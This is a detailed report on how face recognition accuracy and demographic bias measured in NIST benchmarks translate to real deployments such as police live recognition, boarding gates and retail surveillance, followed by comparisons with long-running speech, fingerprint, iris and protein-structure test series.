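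NIST tests search algorithms separately. In an experiment described in December 2025, it used 858,098 application photographs to search a gallery of border-crossing pictures of about 350,000 people from East Asia, South Asia, West Africa and Eastern Europe. It set each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2% of searches for Eastern European women who were not in the gallery returned a false match, and then counted false matches in the other groups. One algorithm kept every group's rate within three times that level. The rate for East Asian women with another algorithm was about 200 times as high, so roughly two in five searches for an East Asian woman who was not in the gallery returned a false match.

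### One in 16,000 and one in 72

Two other numbers have circulated from a talk Grother gave in June 2026. Liguori (2026) summarised the talk for the meeting's records in *Session 1* and wrote that error rates were uneven across groups, "~1/16,000 → ~1/72". Liguori did not name the groups or the software.

Grother's slides give two false match rates for a single algorithm, which the Slovak company Innovatrics submitted in March 2023. The rate was one in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35 and one in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. Both groups were tested at the same threshold, and both rates exceeded its nominal false match rate of about one in 33,000. Grother picked these extremes from a large chart, and they don't describe face recognition in general or the software of 2026.

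Region accounts for only part of the 220-fold difference. Another chart in the slides uses the same algorithm and threshold but covers only men aged 20 to 35. It gives a rate of about one in 24,000 for Polish men (a little lower than on the other slide), one in 2,200 for Nigerian men and one in 1,550 for Ghanaian men. The rate for young Nigerian men is therefore about eleven times that for young Polish men. Most of the remaining factor of 20 to 30 comes from comparing young men with old women. The rate was also high among young women, at about one in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under.

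This difference is about a third of the 700-fold difference in the 2022 report, but the gap did not necessarily shrink by that much, because the Polish men in the two comparisons were of different ages and nothing indicates that the algorithm was the same.

Grother also showed results for 38 search algorithms from the experiment with four regions. These results give a better idea of the typical algorithm than any single extreme does. The table gives the median for the 38 algorithms, calculated from the rates printed on the chart.

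| Group searched for | Searches with a false match | Compared with Eastern European women | Same comparison, adjusted for gallery size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern European women | 0.2% | 1 | 1 |
| West African women | about 4% | about 20 times | about 50 times |
| East Asian women | about 8% | about 40 times | about 12 times |

The adjustment is necessary because the gallery contained 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and only 10,675 West African women. East Asian women had the most false matches partly because there were so many of them, but West African women had a much higher false match rate per comparison. The adjustment assumes that each search consists of separate comparisons, so it is only approximate for algorithms that work differently. For two of the 38 algorithms, no group's rate was more than about three times that of Eastern European women.

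The chart includes old and new algorithms from companies such as NEC and Idemia, and NIST had published it by December 2025. There is less evidence about new results from 2026. IDEMIA Public Security announced in August that it was in the "Top Tier in Fairness" for false positives in searches, but that doesn't show how large its gaps between groups are. In September, Singal reported that demographic disparities persisted in the 1:1 test.

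### The competing predictions

Grother and colleagues wrote in their 2019 report that the most accurate algorithms make far fewer errors and "can therefore be expected to have smaller demographic differentials". In NIST's announcement of the report, Grother also called the results from Chinese algorithms an encouraging sign that more diverse training data might lead to more equitable outcomes, if developers could use such data.

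Forecasts that these differences would persist are harder to find. The clearest recent statement of that view is the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. The article argues that the systems "are known to make more errors on certain populations" and that how people use them is a key part of the harm. It appeared in 2026, so it describes outcomes more than it predicts them.

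Neither side named a measure, a size or a date, so their predictions can be judged only by direction. That judgment depends on the kind of error and the software.

For misses, the optimists have largely been right about the leading algorithms. According to Paravision's *Benchmarked performance for your peace of mind*, the company's algorithm missed less than 0.65% of every demographic group in June 2023, at a false match rate of one in 100,000. This is the supplier's own account of a NIST test, but if it is correct, the miss rates of any two groups differed by less than 0.65 percentage points. In the 2002 searches, the gap between men and women alone was six to nine points.

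The ratios may not have changed much. Grother reported in 2026 that men were still easier to recognise than women, except in their teens, and that accuracy was still best between the ages of 30 and 60. Algorithms are still less accurate on teenagers because their faces change quickly. Clearview AI's algorithm of February 2024 missed 15.5% of girls and 22.3% of boys whom NIST had enrolled as young teenagers and searched for ten years later, and better photography wouldn't have prevented most of those misses.

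With a typical algorithm, gaps in misses can still be large. If one of two equal-sized groups has three times as many misses as the other, their miss rates on border photographs would differ by 0.28 percentage points with the best algorithm and 4.7 points with the median one, based on overall miss rates in October 2026. Verihubs similarly reports that in NIST's 2022 study, miss rates varied more between algorithms than between groups. A buyer can reduce this gap by choosing more accurate software.

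That strategy is much less dependable for false matches. Grother's own counterexample is an algorithm that the Chinese company CloudWalk submitted in December 2020. He used it to ask whether the most accurate algorithm is unbiased, and his chart shows that it wasn't. Its false match rate was low on Chinese faces but reached about one in 150 for the worst group, at a threshold with a nominal rate of one in 33,000.

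Some leading developers have nevertheless come close to closing the gap. Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms* reported in 2022 that one of Idemia's algorithms had near-identical false match rates across groups. The algorithm also ranked fourth for accuracy on mugshots, border photographs and kiosk photographs, so it wasn't simply inaccurate for everyone. Paravision claimed the lowest worst-case false match rate of any developer in 2023. Both companies were describing their own products, but NIST wrote in December 2025 that some developers had addressed the differences since 2019. The optimists were right that the gap could be closed, but high accuracy wasn't enough, and developers apparently had to work on the problem directly.

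It is still unknown whether broader training data made the difference. The developers with even results haven't published enough about their methods to show whether they added more faces, trained the network to equalise its scores, or adjusted the scores afterwards. Kotwal and Marcel (2025), in *Review of Demographic Bias in Face Recognition*, still treated the causes and remedies as an active area of research.

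The prediction that the gap would persist has held up for false matches in the typical algorithm. The middle values among Grother's 38 search algorithms, about 20 and 40 times the rate for Eastern European women, fall within the range of ten to more than 100 times that NIST reported in 2019. The two results come from different tests, so the typical gap may have narrowed somewhat, but it clearly hasn't closed. Systems in use can be further behind. A British evaluation found higher error rates for women, older people and people with darker skin in software that Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* described as out of date.

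An owner who has to keep using such an algorithm can still protect the worst-affected group by setting the threshold for that group instead of for the average, as NIST recommends. This causes more misses for everyone, but the increase is smallest with the most accurate algorithms.

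## From test scores to performance in use

NIST's face recognition tests start with existing photographs. A system in use has to take its own, often of people who are walking or looking elsewhere, and then somebody has to act on the result.

### Three kinds of test

International standards cover three kinds of test. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7* (Grother, Hom and colleagues, 2021) explains which questions each can answer.

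| Kind of test | What testers do | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Run software on stored images of known people | Cameras, staff and the behaviour of users |
| Scenario | Have volunteers use a whole system in a laboratory that imitates the real site | The real population and the pressures of real use |
| Operational | Study a system in actual use | Usually the true identities of the people who pass, and so the number of misses |

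Technology tests, the kind NIST runs, are the only practical way to measure very low false match rates. A scenario test with 500 volunteers gives only 124,750 pairs of people to compare, too few to measure a rate of one in a million. But it can show that a camera fails to trigger or that people look in the wrong place, which a test on stored photographs can't. The Department of Homeland Security runs scenario tests at its Maryland Test Facility, and Grother and colleagues refer airlines to such tests for choosing between cameras.

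An operational test is run on the people and in the place the system is meant for, but measuring the system can disturb it, and testers seldom know who everyone is. The 2002 airport trials avoided the identity problem by sending employees through real checkpoints.

### What can fail at a boarding gate

In late 2018 the United States began a pilot in which passengers boarded aircraft using face recognition. A camera at the gate photographs each passenger, and software searches a small gallery of earlier photographs of the people booked on the flight. A match replaces the boarding pass and, for visa holders, serves as a record that they have left the country.

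Things can go wrong before the software compares any faces. The government may have no earlier photograph of a first-time visitor, or may fail to find the photograph of a passenger who has married and changed names. During visits to five airports in June 2019, Grother saw some cameras that never triggered and others that triggered only after the passenger had stepped away and come back. Airline staff also send some passengers to an agent for a paper check because the camera isn't working well for them or to keep the queue moving.

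Errors in the search itself can affect other passengers. If the software mistakes one passenger for another on the same flight, the second passenger may be turned away at the camera. Grother saw this happen too, and he saw cameras accidentally photograph gate staff, whom the software then matched to passengers.

NIST's miss rate covers only part of this chain. For a passenger who makes one attempt,

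share boarding by face = share enrolled × share photographed × (1 − FNIR).

Suppose 98% of passengers are in the gallery, the camera photographs 97% of those, and the software misses 0.5% of the people photographed. Then 94.6% of passengers board by face. Halving the software's miss rate would raise that to only 94.8%, while photographing every passenger would raise it to 97.5%. These percentages are invented, but they show how a large gain on a benchmark can make little difference at the gate.

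### The capture envelope

Even when the camera works, the picture may be unsuitable. Grother uses the term "capture envelope" for the conditions in which the software is expected to work. They include lighting, expression, resolution, blur and whether anything covers the face. His limits for head angle are 8 degrees of sideways tilt and 5 degrees of turning left, right, up or down. The best algorithms often succeed far outside those limits, as his searches with profile views of himself showed, but a system's owner can't rely on that.

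In his June 2026 talk, he said that a face search will succeed 100% of the time if the algorithm is recent and among the leaders, the person is in the database, the enrolled photograph is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and its quality problems are limited. He added exceptions, including twins and deliberate attacks. The claim depends heavily on these conditions, and a police force can't control all of them. It can buy a recent algorithm, but it can't make a burglar face the camera or ensure that he is in the database.

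Grother showed that a bad picture can cause false matches as well as misses. In one example, an image of 32 by 24 pixels got a high score against a photograph of someone else. In another of his charts, both error rates rose as heads turned further from the camera. A threshold that gives a false match rate of one in a million on good portraits may therefore give a much higher rate on stills from a security camera. Grother advises owners to keep such images out of the software.

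Misses can rise sharply even when the people photographed cooperate. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the algorithm that led NIST's mugshot test in March 2026 missed about 18 times as many matches when it compared kiosk pictures with visa photographs.

### Video and crowds

Video adds motion blur, distance and awkward angles, though it also gives the software many frames to choose from. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) reported how 31 algorithms from 11 developers did in 2024 on footage NIST had also used in 2015. Most galleries held still photographs, and each search used one video clip.

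| Footage | People in gallery | False positives allowed | Best miss rate, 2015 | Best miss rate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding gate | 48,000 | 1 | 9% | 0% |
| Luggage area | 4,800 | 1 | 45% | 0% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 10 | 26% | 1% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 200 | 24% | 3% |
| Airport concourse | 48,000 | 10 | 35% | 5% |
| Television journalism | 935 | 100 | 62% | 20% |

The zeros are rounded. NIST used 250 actors at the boarding gate, and missing one of them would still round to 0%. The rows have different operating points, so the settings can't be ranked fairly against each other, but each row is a like-for-like comparison between 2015 and 2024. Every setting improved. The improvement was smallest, relative to the 2015 miss rate, in the journalism footage, where celebrities often appear at steep angles and the enrolled images are uncontrolled too.

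NIST also added footage shot from much further away. With a gallery of 48,000 and a false positive rate of 1%, some algorithms could recognise cooperative people at 300 metres, even through turbulent air. Accuracy dropped sharply at 650 metres and beyond.

This was still a technology test, and its time limit was loose. NIST allowed software up to 1.5 seconds per face per frame on one processor core. Software that used all of that time would need about 37 cores to keep up with a single face at 25 frames a second. A live system has to respond within seconds while dozens of people walk by, and it may skip faces or frames to do so.

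The best measurement of how much that reduces accuracy comes from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's counterpart to NIST. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) tested the NEC software that police in London and South Wales were using. In July and August 2022, volunteers mingled with the public at five police deployments of live face recognition. The researchers kept them off the real watchlists to avoid disrupting the police, saved the video, and later ran it through the software with the volunteers' photographs on test watchlists. The test therefore used real crowds, cameras and daylight, but no officer acted on the results.

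At the default threshold, the live system found the volunteers 89% of the time. When the same software used good still photographs of the same people to search about 178,000 images, it ranked the right person first every time. Some of that gap comes from the threshold, which applied only to the live searches, and the rest comes from conditions in the street. Live success rates ranged from 83% to 94% depending on the environment, and fell when the area in front of the camera was crowded.

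The system found only 83% of volunteers under 20. Mansfield attributed this partly to height, because taller people hid shorter ones from the camera. But all the volunteers under 18 came on the busiest day, so the test couldn't fully separate the effect of age from that of the crowd. Better face-matching algorithms wouldn't help the system find people whose faces are hidden from the camera.

The software had still improved a lot. In earlier police trials, older versions had found 72% of the people they should have and raised a false alert for about one passer-by in 1,000, with watchlists of 2,000 to 4,000 images. In 2022, the false alert rate was one in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000.

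### False alerts and base rates

Whether a false alert for one in 1,000 passers-by is acceptable depends on how many passers-by are on the watchlist. Suppose that 100,000 people walk past a camera and 10 of them are on the list. The system has a false positive rate of 0.1% and misses 10% of the people it should find. It correctly flags nine of the 10 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 99,990, which is about 100 people. Nine of the roughly 109 alerts are right, or 8%, although the system handled 99.9% of passers-by correctly.

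If p is the share of passers-by on the list, m the miss rate and f the false positive rate, then

share of alerts that are right = p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f].

When p is tiny, the share of correct alerts depends far more on the false positive rate f than on the miss rate m. In the example, halving m would raise that share from 8.3% to 8.7%, while cutting f to a tenth would raise it to 47%.

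With the error rates that Mansfield measured for a watchlist of 10,000, the same crowd would produce about nine true alerts and 17 false ones, so about a third of the alerts would be right. He put the false positive rate for a watchlist of 1,000 at one in 60,000, which is ten times lower. If the police shortened the list by dropping names at random, though, still only about a third of the alerts would be right, because one listed person would walk past instead of 10 and true alerts would fall along with false ones. A shorter list raises that share only if the police keep the people most likely to pass the camera.

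### Results from British police

Police have since reported far fewer false alerts in deployments than these calculations suggest. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) gives figures for London, and its *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* gives figures for a trial in Croydon with cameras on lampposts. Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition* covered a trial by immigration officers at the Welsh port of Holyhead, and Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reported on railway police in London.

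| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 10 | 962 |
| Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | over 470,000 | 1 | 173 |
| Holyhead, November 2025 | about 7,500 | 0 | 1 |
| London railways | over 500,000 | 1 | 0 |

In London, the false alert rate was about one in 300,000, a fiftieth of Mansfield's estimate for a large watchlist. There were also about 32 arrests for every 100,000 faces scanned, a higher base rate than in the example. If every arrest followed a correct alert, then among alerts that either led to an arrest or proved false, about 99% were correct.

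A higher threshold may explain much of the difference in false alerts. Mansfield's test used 0.60, the software's default, and he found no false positives at 0.64 or above. The Holyhead trial used 0.64. The deployment figures are good evidence that few innocent people were stopped. But a higher threshold also causes more misses, and none of these deployments could count the wanted people who walked past unnoticed.

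The Holyhead trial was too small to show much. The operators aimed for a false alert rate of at most 0.1%, which would have allowed seven or eight false alerts in 7,500. There were none, which is encouraging but statistically compatible with a true rate as high as one in 2,500.

The railway trial is more informative because it had almost the same false alert rate as Croydon but a very different outcome. The police spent £320,000 and made no arrests directly from face recognition. Perhaps few wanted people passed those cameras, or perhaps the system missed them. A test of the software couldn't have predicted the result in either case, because the result depended on who was on the watchlist and where they went.

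Ten false alerts in a year are also too few to show whether the system treats groups equally. According to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, eight of the ten involved black people, and the Metropolitan Police said the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether that is right depends on what share of the people scanned were black. If half were, at least eight of ten false alerts would involve black people by chance about 5% of the time. If 30% were, that would happen about 0.2% of the time, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

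### Old software in service

A benchmark's best result describes software that most agencies don't yet have. In April 2025, Grother warned agencies about the risk of keeping old algorithms. At a false match rate of one in a million, an old algorithm on his chart missed 28% of genuine matches, and a recent one missed less than 0.2%. Until it upgraded, an agency using the old algorithm would miss at least 140 times as many genuine matches as one using the recent algorithm.

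NIST's airport study gives a less extreme example that is closer to actual use. NEC supplied the face matching for the American boarding system. Its NEC-3 algorithm of October 2018 was one of the two best in large mugshot searches that year and was still in the top five in 2021. When Grother and colleagues tested NEC-3 on photographs from airports, it missed 1.29% of travellers. An algorithm that VisionLabs submitted in 2021 missed 0.13%. With 420 passengers on each flight, NEC-3 would miss about five people per flight, and the VisionLabs algorithm would miss about one person every two flights.

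NEC-3's age explains only part of its higher miss rate, because a Microsoft algorithm from the same month missed 0.71%. A buyer who chose NEC-3 because it led in mugshot searches would have had nearly twice as many misses at the gate as one who chose Microsoft's algorithm. NEC had probably improved its product by 2021, and the study doesn't establish which version airports were using.

When upgrading to a new algorithm, the system's owner has to process every enrolled photograph again, because different algorithms' templates are generally incompatible. The owner also has to choose and test a new threshold, because the algorithms' scores have no common scale. Grother and colleagues advise buyers to consider speed, stability and cost as well as accuracy when they plan upgrades.

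Britain's Police National Database shows how long an old version can last. Biometric Update reported that the database used version 5.5 of Cognitec's software, released in 2020, and that Cognitec had reached version 5.9 by the time the government published a test of the older version in December 2025. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test, which used 3,513 photographs of volunteers and a gallery of about 180,000 images. Version 5.5 ranked the right person first in 3,510 searches.

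That near-perfect score came from easy photographs, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. Photographers had retaken many of the shots that were blurred or showed closed eyes. The score shows that a five-year-old algorithm isn't necessarily bad, but we can't use it to judge how well the software recognizes a hooded person on a security camera.

The results also changed greatly when the laboratory applied a threshold:

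| Threshold | Result |
|---|---|
| None | The right person came first in 99.9% of searches |
| 0.9 | The software found 91.9% of people, with no false positives |
| 0.8 | False positives in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people |

At a threshold of 0.8, almost one in ten searches for a black woman who was not in the gallery returned a false match. All these results come from the same software and the same pictures, so a police force that knew only the 99.9% figure would know very little about what its officers would see.

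The government intends to use a different algorithm, from Idemia, in a new national matching service, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a separate test. The National Physical Laboratory (2026) has since tested live face recognition software from another company, Corsight, on the same set of images from 2022. Reusing the set makes products easier to compare, but it adds no evidence about newer cameras or different streets.

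### Thresholds and human review

Customers can misuse good software by leaving its default settings unchanged. The ACLU ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's Rekognition and reported that it wrongly matched 28 of them to mugshots. As FAS recounts, the ACLU had used the default confidence threshold of 80%, and Amazon replied that its documentation recommended 99% for police work. The ACLU answered that a product with a dangerous default and little guidance was a hazard. The test was a poor measure of Rekognition's accuracy at the recommended setting, but it illustrated the results a customer would get by keeping the default.

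Police forces usually rely on people to catch the remaining mistakes. How well that works depends on what the reviewer can check. When a live camera raises an alert in the street, officers can check the person in front of them. The Metropolitan Police says London's system wrongly flagged ten people in the year to September 2025. Officers didn't stop four of them and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. Nobody was arrested because of a false alert.

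In an investigation, the person in the photograph is absent, so the reviewer can only compare two pictures. The software also makes the comparison harder, because it has searched perhaps millions of faces for the ones most like the suspect's. If the suspect isn't in the gallery, the top candidate is an innocent person selected for looking like him, and a larger gallery will tend to contain a closer lookalike. If a witness then picks that person out of a line-up, the identification is weaker evidence than usual, because the person was put there for resembling the suspect.

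FAS argues that having a human confirm the result isn't enough, because the software is often more accurate than people and tends to fail on pictures that people find hard too. In the case of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested for theft, the surveillance image was so poor that a person comparing it with his photograph would struggle to say whether the two matched. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Cognitec test states that everyone who uses the Police National Database receives training, which can help but can't recover detail that isn't in the picture.

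### Wrongful arrests

As of March 2026, FAS had counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face recognition, mostly of black people. The true number is probably higher, since a suspect may never learn that the police used the software. There is also no good denominator for estimating an error rate. New York's police made 2,878 arrests resulting from face recognition in their first five years of using it, but that figure doesn't show how many were of the right person.

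Police wanted a man for a brutal assault and had a grainy picture of him in a hood, his face partly hidden. The picture was well outside the capture envelope, and FAS judged that nobody could expect a reliable identification from it. The police searched with it anyway, and the software proposed Christopher Gatlin as a possible match. They arrested him without corroborating evidence. He spent 17 months in jail, and clearing his name took two years.

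A more accurate algorithm might have spared Gatlin by ranking someone else first, but if the attacker wasn't in the gallery, that person would have been innocent too. Either of two rules would have protected Gatlin regardless of the software's benchmark score. One would have barred police from searching with such a poor image. The other would have required them to treat the match as a lead and find independent evidence before making an arrest.

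Police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after a false face recognition match and held her for 11 hours. She was eight months pregnant, and surveillance footage showed that the carjacker was not. Better software might have prevented the false match, but the police already had the evidence to reject it. They arrested her because they failed to check the match against that evidence, which would have taken minutes.

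The same check was missing when police arrested a grandmother in Tennessee for bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. She spent nearly six months in jail and, unable to pay her bills, lost her home.

### Rite Aid

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 to look for people it suspected of shoplifting. Its first mistake was using poor-quality photographs in the gallery. It then put the system mainly in stores in non-white neighbourhoods, so most of the errors affected people living there. When the software raised an alert, employees with little training decided what to do. They confronted customers, told some to leave, and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl.

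The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, found that Rite Aid's face recognition system had generated thousands of false matches, and that these were more common in stores serving mainly black and Asian communities. It also faulted the company's safeguards before the launch. In December 2023 the commission barred Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores for five years.

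Better software would have prevented more harm here than in the arrests, because employees acted directly on the alerts. An algorithm with a low false positive rate for every group, set to a strict threshold, would have flagged fewer innocent customers. But many of the alerts could still have been wrong, because poor photographs can raise the false match rate of even good software, and shoplifters on a watchlist are a tiny share of a pharmacy's customers. Rite Aid could have discovered the problem without a benchmark by recording how often its alerts were wrong, and it could have stopped using the software when that number grew.

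### Border gates and phones

Accuracy on stored photographs has carried over to use much better where people cooperate and somebody controls the camera. To estimate how boarding by face recognition would work, Grother and colleagues simulated 567 flights with 420 passengers each. They searched each flight's gallery with photographs of real travellers leaving the United States, and allowed a false positive in one of every 3,333 searches.

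With one earlier photograph of each passenger, the best algorithm recognised everyone on 428 of the 567 flights. That rose to 545 flights when it had an average of six earlier photographs per passenger. Seven algorithms from 2020 and 2021 recognised at least 99.5% of travellers on a single attempt using one earlier photograph. In 2007, American law set a target of verifying 97% of departures, and almost all the algorithms in the study met it.

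The small gallery is a big part of the reason. If comparisons are independent, limiting false positives to one in 3,333 searches of a 420-person gallery requires a false match rate of about one in 1.4 million. Current algorithms can achieve that with few misses. Searches of millions of people need far lower rates. Even at a central airport checkpoint with 42,000 people enrolled, misses were often three times as common as at a gate, though the best algorithms missed fewer than 1% of travellers.

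These were simulations, and Grother and colleagues warned that real results could be better or worse. They couldn't link the photographs to actual flights or be sure that the photographs were typical. In 2019 they had planned to test the operational software on images from real boarding, but they couldn't, partly because of the pandemic. Still, the cameras and passengers were of the kind found at a boarding gate, so the results are a much safer basis for a forecast than a mugshot score. A passenger whom the software fails to recognize can also try again or show a passport to the gate agent.

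Unlocking a phone is easier still. The phone compares its user with only one enrolled owner. That owner holds it at a convenient distance, wants to be recognised, and can try again or type a passcode. FAS cites an estimate that 131 million Americans use face recognition every day, for tasks such as unlocking phones and opening banking apps.

The base rate helps here, whereas it hurts in a street search. Suppose strangers make 1,000 of every million attempts to unlock a phone. At Apple's stated false match rate for Face ID of one in a million, the chance that any of those 1,000 attempts succeeds is about one in 1,000.

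Apple's figure is self-reported and applies to a random stranger. The company warns that the risk is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13, and that it rises further when users unlock the phone while wearing a face mask. The false match rate also doesn't cover a thief who holds up a photograph of the owner or wears a mask of the owner's face. NIST runs a separate evaluation of software meant to detect such attacks.

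## Whether other long-running test series show the same pattern

Face recognition improved slowly in NIST's mugshot searches until 2014 and then very quickly until 2018. Speech recognition, protein structure prediction and image classification also improved suddenly, in each case mainly because of deep neural networks. Fingerprint and iris tests show no clear jump. Contests in detecting fake biometrics show that errors can rise when attackers change their methods.

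### Speech recognition

NIST has worked on speech recognition tests since the mid-1980s. Its main measure is the word error rate,

WER = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words actually spoken.

Entrants saw the correct transcripts only after a round was over, and the test then became practice material for the next round. NIST also kept moving to harder speech, from people reading aloud to broadcasts, telephone calls and meetings. Fiscus, Ajot and Garofolo explain in *The Rich Transcription 2007 Meeting Recognition Evaluation* that when software approaches human accuracy, ambiguities in the transcripts make up more of the measured error, and careful testing becomes expensive.

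The best-known long record comes from Switchboard, a collection of phone calls in which strangers discuss an assigned topic. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) gives the results up to 2015.

| Date | Test | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Early Switchboard test | 43% |
| 2000 | NIST's 2000 test | 19.3% |
| 2004 | NIST's 2004 test | 15.2% |
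| May 2015 | NIST's 2000 test | 8.0% |
| October 2016 | NIST's 2000 test | 5.8% |
| March 2017 | NIST's 2000 test | 5.5% |
| August 2017 | NIST's 2000 test | 5.1% |

In May 2010 Robert Fortner declared speech recognition dead. His essay *Rest in Peas* (2010) said that accuracy had levelled off at 80% in 2001 and that progress had "clearly halted". Jeff Atwood agreed in Coding Horror's *Whatever Happened to Voice Recognition?*

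A better test contradicts them about the early 2000s. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, measured progress in speech recognition on a fixed set of phone calls and withheld the transcripts and detailed results. *EARS STT Overview* (Woodland, 2004) reports that the error rate fell from a baseline of 27.8% for 2002 systems to 17.4% in 2003. *The 2004 BBN/LIMSI 20xRT English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Prasad, Matsoukas and colleagues) reports 13.5% for 2004. The error rate halved in about two years, and the systems beat DARPA's target both times.

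Fortner also wrote that NIST last tested conversational speech in 2002, but NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* lists telephone tests in 2003 and 2004. From 2005 the series covered only meetings, so its record for telephone speech ended while errors were still falling quickly. The meeting tests do show a plateau. With a microphone on each speaker's head, the best error rate was 32.7% in 2004, 25.9% in 2005, 24.2% in 2006 and 25.7% in 2007. NIST used different meetings each year, so the small rise in 2007 may not mean that systems got worse.

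Neural networks then replaced the older statistical models of speech sounds. Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, cut the error rate on calls from NIST's 2003 test by about a third, from 27.4% to 18.5%. The best system of 2003 had already scored 17.4% on similar calls, but with no limit on computing time, while theirs was a simple system that processed each call once. A forecaster who followed only record scores could easily have missed the change, but would have seen it by comparing old and new methods in otherwise similar systems.

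More data had already helped the older methods. When Prasad and colleagues added 1,930 hours of calls to their existing 370 hours and added the transcripts to their language model, the error rate fell from 24.6% to 21.5%.

In May 2015, Saon and colleagues extrapolated from past results and expected speech recognition software to match human accuracy "within the next decade". By one measure, it took 17 months. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) reported error rates of 5.8% for Microsoft's system and 5.9% for professional transcribers in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*. IBM disagreed in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), reporting an error rate of 5.1% for its own transcribers. Microsoft reached 5.1% in August 2017, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Speech Recognition Tech Sets New Record*.

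The IBM forecast had assumed a human error rate of about 4%, a figure that Xiong and colleagues traced to a "personal communication". A later record of 4.3% was still slightly worse than that. If that record stood until 2025, the forecast was slightly too optimistic by its own 4% standard, though too cautious by the other two. Anyone who predicts when software will match people has to specify which people and how carefully they work.

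By then the test had little room left to show further progress. *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved* (2017) pointed out that it consisted of 40 conversations between native English speakers. The recordings had been public for years, and most of the speakers also appear in the training data. On calls between friends and relatives, Microsoft's system had an error rate of 11.0%, and IBM called human parity on those calls "a distant dream".

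NIST started a new series in 2017, described in its *Open Speech Analytic Technologies Evaluations*, with recordings made in very difficult acoustic conditions. Developers also compare models on a public leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. IBM's George Saon told Tech Brew (2025) that accents, background noise and overlapping voices still caused problems. Hannun (2021), in *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030*, expected general accuracy to improve less in the 2020s than in the 2010s.

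### Fingerprints and irises

NIST's fingerprint tests, like its face tests, use images that developers never see. In 2003 the best system missed 1.4% of matches with one finger and 0.4% with two, at a false match rate of one in 10,000. In 2012 the best software missed 1.9% with one index finger and 0.27% with two. The 2012 test was much harder, so these similar miss rates understate the progress. Software had to search a gallery with false matches in no more than one of every 1,000 searches. With 100,000 people enrolled, that means a false match rate of about one in 100 million comparisons.

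NIST did not repeat the search test for 13 years. Biometric Update's *NIST relaunches 1-to-N fingerprint biometrics matching evaluations* reported that the company Tech5 had a miss rate of 0.1% in a test that used index fingers and the same limit on false positives as in 2012. Misses have fallen about nineteenfold since 2012 if each search used one finger, but less than threefold if each used two, and the article doesn't specify which. Results from only two dates also can't show whether the improvement was sudden.

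Prints from crime scenes are harder to match because they are often partial or smudged. Fiumara (2025), in *Friction Ridge Technology Evaluations at NIST*, compared each developer's first and latest entries on the same set of prints. These are the misses for three of them:

| Developer | Rank one, first entry | Rank one, latest | FPIR 1%, first entry | FPIR 1%, latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDEMIA | 10.4% | 3.8% | 17.5% | 6.2% |
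| NEC | 41.1% | 9.6% | 62.4% | 16.9% |
| Beijing Hisign | 7.4% | 4.9% | 17.9% | 52.7% |

Hisign's software became better at ranking the right person first but much worse at giving that person a score high enough to act on. Fiumara doesn't date the first entries, so nobody can calculate a halving time from these figures. The figures show that the matching of crime-scene prints could still improve a lot.

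Iris recognition was already accurate in NIST's 2006 test, where the best software missed about 1% of matches at a false match rate of one in 1,000, much like the best face software that year. By 2018 the best iris software missed less than 1% at a false match rate of one in 100,000. The two tests used different images, so the results don't give an exact rate of progress. Some of the remaining errors come from capturing the image rather than matching it. Stephanie Schuckers reports in *Challenges in Biometrics* (2026) that most false rejections in her study of children came from poor captures, and that the children's irises barely changed over time.

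### Protein structure prediction

CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has run every two years since 1994. Entrants receive a protein's amino acid sequence and predict its three-dimensional shape. Laboratories have worked out the shape by experiment, or are about to, but haven't published it, so the answers are new each time and can't be in any training set.

The main score, GDT, runs from 0 to 100. Assessors overlay the predicted shape on the real one and measure the percentage of amino acids that lie within a given distance of their true position. They do this for four distances, measured in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), and take the average:

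GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4.

The best group's median score on the hardest proteins, which resemble no known structure, stayed at about 40 or below from 2006 to 2016. DeepMind's AlphaFold scored just under 60 on them in 2018, and its successor scored 87 in 2020. The successor's median across all proteins that year was 92.4, and the organisers regarded a score of about 90 as comparable with experimental results.

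The jump had some warning signs. Parts of a protein that touch tend to mutate together as the protein evolves, and by 2016 several groups were using neural networks to find such contacts. AlphaFold predicted distances between amino acids as well as contacts. For 2020 DeepMind built a new network that produced the whole structure directly. Both versions depended on decades of published experiments, which had produced about 170,000 known structures by 2020.

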